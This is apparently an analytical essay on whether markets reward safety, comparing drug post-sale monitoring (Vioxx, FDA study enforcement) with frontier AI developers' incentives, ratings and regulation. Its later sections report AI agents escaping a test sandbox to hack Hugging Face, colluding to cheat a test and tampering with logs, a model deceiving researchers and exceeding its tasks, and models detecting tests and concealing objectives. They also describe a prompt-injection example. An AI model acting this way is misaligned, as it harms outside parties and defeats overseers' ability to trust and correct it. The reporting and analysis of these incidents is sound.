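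If the study confirms the danger, the regulator can require a warning, restrict who may take the drug or remove it from sale. But doctors may ignore warnings. In 1998 the FDA added a warning to the label of Propulsid, a heartburn drug, listing groups of patients who should not take it. GAO reports that the share of users in those groups did not fall significantly.

The initial report is the weakest part of monitoring. A review of 37 studies from 12 countries, cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, found that doctors and patients typically failed to report 94% of reactions. Reporting rates for severe reactions vary widely. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's national system received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. One Australian centre reported 71.6% of its severe skin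 reactions.

If people under-report all reactions to all drugs equally, the reporting ratio stays the same, but a signal takes longer to appear. If 100,000 people take a drug that causes a reaction in 1 in 10,000 of them, ten will have the reaction. If each case has a 6% chance of being reported, there is a 54% chance that the regulator hears of none.

### Vioxx, a painkiller that was easier on the stomach

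Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller from the American company Merck, shows how marketable safety can distract from a larger danger. Older anti-inflammatory drugs, such as naproxen, block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Vioxx mainly blocked the other. Doctors regularly saw patients with ulcers and bleeding caused by the older drugs, so they could recognize the benefit of a drug less likely to harm the stomach. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, and in 2000 Merck spent about $160 million advertising it to the public.

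To support the claim that Vioxx was safer for the stomach, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. For a median of nine months, half took Vioxx at twice the usual long-term dose and half took naproxen.

| | Vioxx (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and similar events | 56 | 121 |
| The most serious of these | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attacks | 20 | 4 |

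Vioxx more than halved the number of serious stomach and bowel events, but the 21 it prevented came with 16 additional heart attacks.

Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx had done no harm. The trial couldn't settle this because it had no placebo group. But for Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. In a 2004 *Lancet* paper that combined the available studies, Jüni and colleagues estimated that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%. At that rate, the naproxen group would have had about five heart attacks without the drug, still far fewer than the 20 in the Vioxx group. However, there were so few heart attacks that chance may have exaggerated the gap.

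The *New England Journal of Medicine* article on VIGOR, published in November 2000, reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The other three happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. Merck had given the full count to the FDA in October 2000. In December 2005 the journal's editors wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about the missing cases well before publication. The authors replied in 2006 that they had followed a plan made in advance.

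In 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down findings about heart attacks, and in April 2002 the agency added those findings to the label. Reports from doctors did little to resolve the dispute over the drug's risk. GAO writes that FDA safety staff thought data collected after sale could not establish whether Vioxx caused heart problems, which are common among elderly people anyway.

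The answer came from APPROVe, another trial that Merck was running for commercial reasons. It compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel, a possible new use. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other problem caused by a clot, against 26 of 1,299 on placebo. That was 1.50 events a year per 100 patients on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Over three years, a doctor with 50 similar patients taking Vioxx would have expected about two such events instead of one, and could not have identified which one was due to the drug.

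Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, within about a week of learning the results, without an order from any regulator. The drug had earned $2.5 billion in 2003. Merck's shares fell by more than a quarter in a day.

FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This total is much less certain than the results of Merck's trials, because it combines the increase in risk found in those trials with an estimate of how many people took the drug and how often such people have heart disease. In 2007, after winning most of the cases that reached a jury, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits. The settlement was less than two years of Vioxx sales. It was equivalent to $35,000 to $55,000 for each case in Graham's estimate, although most of those patients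 never sued. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay another $950 million over its marketing of the drug and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

Vioxx complicates the hypothesis about visible and rare risks. Heart attacks are common, but buyers couldn't see this risk because they couldn't tell which heart attacks the drug had caused. Merck had commercial reasons to fund the two trials that exposed the danger, but it designed neither to measure that danger. VIGOR was meant to prove a benefit that doctors already valued, and APPROVe was meant to find a new market. Merck never completed a trial designed mainly to measure Vioxx's effect on the heart, though it had had good reason to run one since 2000.

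### What companies did without compulsion

Before 2007, the FDA had no general power to order a study of a safety problem that emerged after approval. It could request studies, but companies often agreed to them and didn't finish them. GAO cites an estimate that companies completed 17% of post-sale studies in the mid-1980s and 24% between 1991 and 2003.

Official figures could make companies' progress on promised studies look better than it was. In September 2006, companies had not begun 899 of the 1,259 open study commitments for ordinary drugs, according to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2007). Yet the agency classed only 31 as delayed, because it did not count an unstarted study as late until its planned start date had passed.

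After the FDA approved the eczema creams Protopic and Elidel in 2000 and 2001, it received reports of lymphoma and skin cancer in children and adults who had used them. An FDA epidemiologist told GAO that the agency had spent several years trying to get long-term studies from the manufacturer. A long-term safety trial would have cost an estimated $3 million to $7 million, at most about one day of Vioxx sales in 2003. The FDA couldn't easily run one itself, because its contracts with outside researchers came to about $1.1 million a year.

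Companies also published their good results more readily than their bad ones. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared FDA files on 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished, and another 11 appeared in articles that made the results look positive. These trials tested whether the drugs worked, but information about harm was often missing too. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a survey in which 27.1% of trial reports in six leading medical journals gave no information on severe adverse events. It also describes companies disguising the nature of reactions in reports to regulators, with the diet drug dexfenfluramine as an example.

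Some companies acted quickly, at great financial cost. In February 2005 Biogen Idec and Elan suspended sales of Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug approved three months earlier. Two trial patients had developed PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection. Biogen's shares fell by more than 40% that day. Researchers then re-examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found three cases in all, or about 1 in 1,000. Two additional heart attacks would have gone unnoticed, but PML is so unusual that two cases were enough to raise suspicion.

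Tysabri returned to the American market in 2006 with a compulsory monitoring programme, because many patients were willing to accept a known risk for an effective treatment. The law already required the companies to report serious, unexpected reactions, so their disclosure wasn't wholly voluntary, but no rule required them to stop selling the drug.

Pfizer also ended development of a cholesterol drug, torcetrapib, in December 2006, after spending around $800 million on it. In a trial of about 15,000 people, 82 people taking the drug had died, versus 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer still needed FDA approval to sell torcetrapib, so it could hardly have kept those deaths from the agency.

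### Monitoring since the 2007 law

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) advised Congress to consider letting the FDA require studies of drugs already on sale. Congress granted this power in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, signed on 27 September 2007. The FDA could now order studies of serious risks, require label changes and fine companies that did not comply. The law also made companies post the results of many trials in a public register, usually within a year of the trial's end.

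The new power did not end the delays. Of 614 studies that the FDA ordered in 2009 and 2010, companies never started 20% and delayed another 9%, according to an analysis reported in *The Rheumatologist*. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* gives the status as of September 2024.

| | Required studies | Studies companies agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Open in September 2024 | 1,636 | 386 |
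| Behind schedule or abandoned | 489 (30%) | 79 (20%) |
| Begun as obligations in 2018 and since fulfilled | 112 of 316 (35%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |

Companies seem more reliable with studies they volunteer to do than with studies the FDA requires, but the two kinds of study differ. About half of the late required studies were in children, who can be hard to recruit, and companies can decline to promise a study that looks difficult. Of the studies required to investigate serious risks, 25% were late. The FDA counts a study as late if it falls behind its original schedule, even when the agency has since accepted that the company needs more time.

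*Study* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a more favourable count. Researchers found 88 post-sale trials for 370 drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023, and companies had completed 76 of those trials by the end of 2023. This count covers far fewer studies than the FDA's figures, and the FDA counts an obligation as fulfilled only when it has accepted the final report. Companies published 94.4% of the completed effectiveness trials but only 75% of the safety trials. Favourable evidence of effectiveness can help sell a drug, while a safety trial can at best confirm what buyers already assume.

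Enforcement has been weak. Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later* cites industry advisers who said the FDA had never fined a company or forced a drug off the market because of an unfinished study. A review of 560 drugs, reported in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, found that the law had not changed the overall time from approval to the first safety action, though some kinds of action came earlier. This result is hard to interpret because better monitoring should uncover some dangers sooner but also reveal others, years after approval, that would previously have gone unnoticed.

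Regulators quickly process the reports they receive. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) assessed over 101,000 reports of drug reactions in 2024–25 and processed every report of a fatal reaction within 72 hours. In September 2026 it processed 97% of new British reports about medicines and devices within 24 hours, against a target of 90%. The MHRA also collects genetic samples to learn why some patients react badly, and has extended that work to acute pancreatitis linked to GLP-1 medicines, which include the new weight-loss drugs. These figures don't measure how many reactions doctors and patients fail to report.

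Post-sale monitoring matters more when regulators approve drugs on less evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an FDA approval has been one. On average, results also reached the public after the one-year legal deadline.

The FDA approved Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were limited. It ordered the manufacturer to run a study of 300 patients after approval, partly to look for liver damage. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that the company had enrolled only 21 by autumn 2025, a figure the FDA gave when it proposed to withdraw the drug's approval in April 2026. By then the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that Tavneos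 had possibly or probably caused. Even if none of the 21 patients had liver damage, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 7 by the rule of three.

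## Safety as a selling point for frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its business customers notice some failures within days, such as false answers or the wrong files being deleted by an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself). These customers have good reason to pay for fewer such failures, and alignment research has helped to reduce them. It is much less clear that customers will pay to protect other people. In 2026, one developer redesigned a safeguard meant to protect other people because banks, law firms and other businesses objected to it.

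### What business customers want

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gets most of its revenue from large businesses. According to Sacra, an investor data site, about 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. They paid an average of $2.2 million each, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers paid about $230 each. A business that spends millions can afford to test models before buying, as airlines do with engines. *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists reliability, security and business value as the main obstacles to wider adoption.

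Four demands relate to safety, and alignment research helps with three of them.

| What the customer wants | What goes wrong without it | What improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false statements | Staff or clients act on a wrong answer | Training on people's ratings of answers |
| Protection of confidential data | Leaks, or a breach of privacy law | Mostly computer security and contract terms |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | An attacker takes control of an agent through a document it reads | Training the model to rank some instructions above others |
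| Agents that stay within their task | An agent sends, buys or deletes something without permission | Training and testing on the limits of a task |

Hidden instructions are also called prompt injection. For example, an assistant summarizing a customer's email might read a message with a line in white text telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that treats everything it reads as a command will forward the inbox.

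Two published experiments show how alignment work can improve a product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes versions of GPT-3 trained on people's ratings. In tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, these models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original. People also preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from a model more than 100 times its size without this training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, also at OpenAI, 2024) describes a model trained to put its developer's instructions above text from less trusted sources. The model resisted attacks much better after this training, including types that the training had not covered, and lost little of its general ability.

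These failures are frequent enough for a large customer to count. Suppose a company's agents carry out 5,000 tasks a day and exceed their authority once in 10,000 tasks. The company will have about 45 such incidents in three months, and it could tell if a competing model had only half as many. But if the agents did something disastrous once in a billion tasks, the company would wait more than 500 years, on average, to see it. If all customers together ran ten billion tasks a year, it would happen about ten times annually.

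### The dispute over stored data

In 2026, the demand for confidentiality conflicted with a safeguard. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can split the work into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore required customers of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, to let it store their data so that it could look for misuse across many requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would have broken privacy rules.

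Most regulated buyers wanted "zero data retention", in which the developer analyses each request and then discards it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic tells customers that even under zero data retention, it keeps the results of its automated safety checks and may store data where needed to obey the law or combat misuse.

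Anthropic announced a compromise on 1 September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system, developed with the help of more than 100 customers, in which the data will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls and automated systems can still search it for misuse. Eligible customers received zero data retention on the Fable models until the system was ready, so Anthropic gave up the stored records before it had a replacement. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to refuse a compromise.

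When the new system flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it. This suits a bank whose passwords have been stolen, because the bank is a victim and wants to know. It may work less well when the customer, or one of its staff, is misusing the model against somebody else. The original safeguard mainly protected people other than the customer, and customers would not accept the burden it placed on them. The redesign kept much of the safeguard by making it useful to customers too.

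Regulation also helped create the demand. Banks and hospitals asked for confidentiality partly because privacy law makes them responsible for the data they hold, much as the ETOPS rules made reliable engines worth more to airlines. AI customers therefore pay for safety partly to comply with the law.

### Safety branding

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products and too little on safety. Anthropic has since argued that the two go together. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In an information sheet for business customers, Anthropic presents research into safety and the inner workings of models as a way to keep AI reliable for them.

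Safety branding is when a company presents itself to buyers as safer than its rivals. The claim is plausible for reliability, which customers can check. But it also encourages them to assume that a developer whose model rarely makes mistakes in their office will be equally good at preventing a catastrophe. Boeing, GE and Merck all had products that did well on the measures their customers watched but carried a serious danger that those measures didn't show.

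Anthropic also offers its legal structure as evidence. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. This structure could reassure buyers who cannot judge safety for themselves, as guarantees and brand names do in Akerlof's account, but how much it should reassure them is disputed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance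 than one for AI safety.

The same filing also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have a legal reason to be frank in such filings, because investors can sue over undisclosed risks. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. He says it will not slow its development of more capable models unless the rest of the industry does the same.

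Anthropic also tells investors that its stance on safety may lose it business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes its warning of "disproportionate regulatory action". Such action had already begun. Anthropic refused to accept a condition that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since disagreed over that designation. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that other customers may delay purchases, decide not to buy, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic's restrictions would mostly protect people who are not its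 customers, and in this case they led a very large customer to leave.

A prospectus counts harm only when it might cost the company money, as Savage's D does. Chakravorti (2026) criticises Anthropic's filing for this in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. About 30% of the filing covers risks, but it mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of skills that may follow. He proposes a second document on the harms to everyone else, based on a register of AI harms that he created. Anthropic does publish an account of its effects on the public, the *Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". But the company chose the goals in the report and assessed its own progress towards them.

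Some safety advocates reject Anthropic's safety branding. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* that it had signed a joint statement against Anthropic. The signatories object that the company warns about AI systems that improve themselves and escape human control, yet is racing to build them first.

Rivals make safety claims too. In early September OpenAI said that its new Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are not too dangerous. Unlike Volvo's descriptions of the risks of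 driving, an announcement like OpenAI's can serve both purposes, because a model that is too dangerous to release in full must also be very capable.

### How much revenue comes from safety

Public figures do not show how much of Anthropic's revenue is due to safety. Sacra breaks revenue down by customer size, and nobody has published a breakdown by reason for buying. A business that chooses Claude because it makes fewer coding mistakes is paying for both capability and reliability, and may not distinguish between them.

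Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic already had its reputation for safety at the start of that year, so the reputation alone can't explain the increase. A more likely cause is that its models became more capable and could take on much more work. Safety may still have influenced which developer customers chose for that work.

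Revenue then grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers slow by Anthropic's standards. He thinks its models had fallen behind in practical quality, as users disliked several of its recent releases and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions the data-retention problem and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, customers responded within months to a change in relative capability, and a safeguard they disliked lost the company sales. This is one commentator's reading of one quarter, and he does not measure each cause separately.

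A convincing estimate would need a study like Duong and Scott's on crash-test awards. It would compare two AI models with the same abilities and price, only one of which had a recognized mark of safety. Such natural comparisons are rare because developers release new models every few weeks and change abilities, prices and safeguards together.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had finished GPT-6.1 Astra but would not release it because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

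OpenAI held back a model it had planned to launch in October, at a commercial cost. The company expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which is what businesses want from agents. By contrast, Ford sold the Pinto after its fuel tank had failed the carmaker's own tests.

But the faults that made GPT-6.1 Astra unsafe would also have made it a poor product. A business can't leave an agent alone with its accounts if the agent ignores limits and hides what it has done. Many customers would have discovered these faults quickly, and a bad launch could have damaged OpenAI's reputation while it was preparing to sell shares. In Savage's terms, some of the extra safety probably paid for itself by avoiding losses, and customers would have paid for more. OpenAI could have reached the same decision out of concern for its customers, its profits or the public.

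OpenAI also gave up fairly little by waiting, because it still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before.

A harder case would be a model that obeyed its customers perfectly and made them a lot of money, but had a small chance of helping someone cause a disaster. Customers would have no complaint about it, so a developer that shelved it would give up revenue to protect people other than its customers. The Astra decision does not show what OpenAI would do in that case.

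### The AI Safety Index

Customers who can't judge a developer's safety for themselves can consult a rating. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Grades convert to numbers on the American school scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The overall scores in this table come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, and the table shows four of the six areas.

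| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| **Overall score** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** |

All three did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which covers preparations for severe failures of AI. The other six companies received an F on existential safety. An overall score can hide this pattern, so a customer who saw only that Anthropic came first might not realize that it earned a D+ on existential safety, where the possible harm is greatest.

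The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Outsiders can check much of this evidence, but most of it concerns what companies promise and publish. A comparable car rating would be based largely on manufacturers' safety policies, with few crash tests. eWeek advises using the index to compare AI companies' governance, not to rank their products.

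Safety promises are also easier to change than a car's structure. The reviewers accused companies of "moving the goalposts" by altering their own safety commitments. If low grades had been driving away many customers, these companies would have had a reason to keep their commitments, so their retreat is weak evidence that buyers were ignoring the grades.

| | Can outsiders check the data? | Is the tester neutral? | Do results predict harm in use? |
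|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's accident research | Partly: Volvo publishes findings but not the crash records | No | Yes for seat belts, but it did not compare Volvos with other cars |
| IIHS side crash test | Largely, since the procedure is standard | Insurers pay for it and gain from fewer injuries | Drivers of well-rated cars were 70% less likely to die in left-side crashes |
| AI Safety Index | Mostly, because much of the evidence is public | Independent of developers, but its publisher campaigns on AI risk | Unknown |
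| Developers' own model tests | Only as far as the developer allows | No | Uncertain, especially if models recognize tests |

When the institute released the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". His statement does not make the grades wrong, but a sceptical buyer may trust them less than those of an insurer that loses money when its ratings mislead. Insurers, however, have no comparable accident record on which to base ratings of frontier AI.

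Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, distinguishes between a company's safety grade and the harm its technology may cause in use. The reviewers who ranked Anthropic first also criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that a human had made the final decision. If the system did contribute, customers' choice of supplier was unlikely to protect the victims.

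There is no good evidence that the Future of Life Institute's index affects sales. Its grades have barely changed, which makes an effect hard to detect. In an earlier edition covering seven companies, Anthropic scored 2.64 and OpenAI scored 2.10. Anthropic's score was almost the same in July 2026, although its revenue had grown enormously.

A newer project is closer to a crash test because it compares what models do. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents. The worst results were among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Businesses choosing an agent could use these results directly, but the tracker appeared in December 2026, too recently to have had a measurable effect on what they buy.

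### When a model suspects a test

Any rating based on behaviour assumes that a model acts the same way in tests as it does at work. OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news digest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has separately warned policymakers that the monitoring of AI models is advancing too slowly compared with the models. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, but the test result alone can't show whether it does.

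Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share a of cases. It misbehaves at a rate s when it is suspicious and at a rate u when it is not. The rate that testers observe is

a × s + (1 − a) × u

Take two hypothetical models that both suspect a test 96% of the time in the laboratory and 5% of the time at work.

| | Misbehaves when suspicious | Misbehaves when not suspicious | Result in tests | Result at work |
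|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Model B | 0% | 10% | 0.4% | 9.5% |

The two models get the same score, but Model B misbehaves about 24 times as often in use. Customers would soon notice a rate of 9.5%, but they might never notice misbehaviour that was very rare or that the model concealed.

Testers could exclude every case in which the model said it suspected it was being tested. But if the model said so in 96% of 1,000 tests, only 40 would remain. Even if it behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 7.5%, by the rule of three. A model might also be suspicious without saying so.

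Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. A language model could learn to cheat in a similar way without anyone intending it, if training rewards it for behaving well when it appears to be watched. Its developer might then be misled as badly as its customers. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its filing. Nolan reports that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

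More realistic tests would help, though developers would have to keep improving them as models got better at telling tests from real use. Another approach is to watch models in ordinary use, much as the researchers who exposed Volkswagen tested its cars on the road. For AI, that requires records of real work, which many of the biggest customers do not want a developer to keep. Under the new storage arrangements, each customer will hold its own records, so a failure too rare for one business to recognize may go unnoticed unless customers agree to pool their findings.

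## Markets, liability and regulation for catastrophic AI risks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it harmed a company that had no part in the test, so it gives some idea of how a developer and its customers respond when AI agents harm someone else.

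### The Hugging Face break-in

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five datasets belonging to its customers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for days to cheat on the test and had tried to tamper with its logs.

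OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data or the products they used, and it is unclear whether any of those customers left. Any effect on revenue would be hard to isolate because OpenAI and Anthropic had released five new models within weeks of each other by late September, according to Last Week in AI (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). It also delayed a model release for a safety review, and later that month it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. California did not announce an investigation until September, so no legal action had forced these changes, though OpenAI may have expected it.

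The agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, so some of the damage was the firm's own loss (D in Savage's terms), which gave it a private reason to act. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a developer would respond as quickly to a fault that threatened only outsiders.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records. It found the fourth only after noticing, while preparing records for an outside evaluator, that its search had missed some records. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else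 as serious. Customers could not have found any of these incidents.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The outside evaluator was METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). *Risk Report* uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely.

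In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that low risk was the best guess. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

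This matters for the commercial argument because customers pay for more capable models. A car that is safe only because it is slow becomes dangerous with a bigger engine. If the risk from AI models is low because their abilities are limited, demand for better models will gradually remove that protection, and safeguards will have to improve fast enough to replace it.

METR had reached a similar verdict when Anthropic argued in its February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence that the model could not do such work. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),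 METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These reviews depend on the company's cooperation. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, whereas de Havilland's rivals could read in detail why the Comet had failed.

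Developers also have trouble measuring the risk themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each method has shortcomings. Savage also doubted whether airlines could measure their own risk, but an airline can at least count incidents across thousands of similar flights.

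### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

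OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided the case.

The Pinto lawsuits could begin only after someone had been burned, but California is suing OpenAI after an incident in which nobody died and is asking the court to order the company to change its practices. Such a lawsuit can protect people other than the buyer and seller before a disaster happens.

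It is harder to predict how much the case could cost OpenAI. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the company and the foundation behind it. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

A developer can reduce its exposure to the claim about misleading the public by promising less, which weakens that claim as a safety measure. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, but courts have little experience applying nuisance law to AI agents.

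European law is moving closer to ordinary product liability. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a business in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

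### What the new AI laws require

Legislators have also passed laws aimed directly at frontier AI developers. None of the four laws below requires a developer to get general approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must for a new medicine.

| Law | Main requirements | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
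| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The American laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was roughly $35 billion,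 3% of which is about $1 billion.

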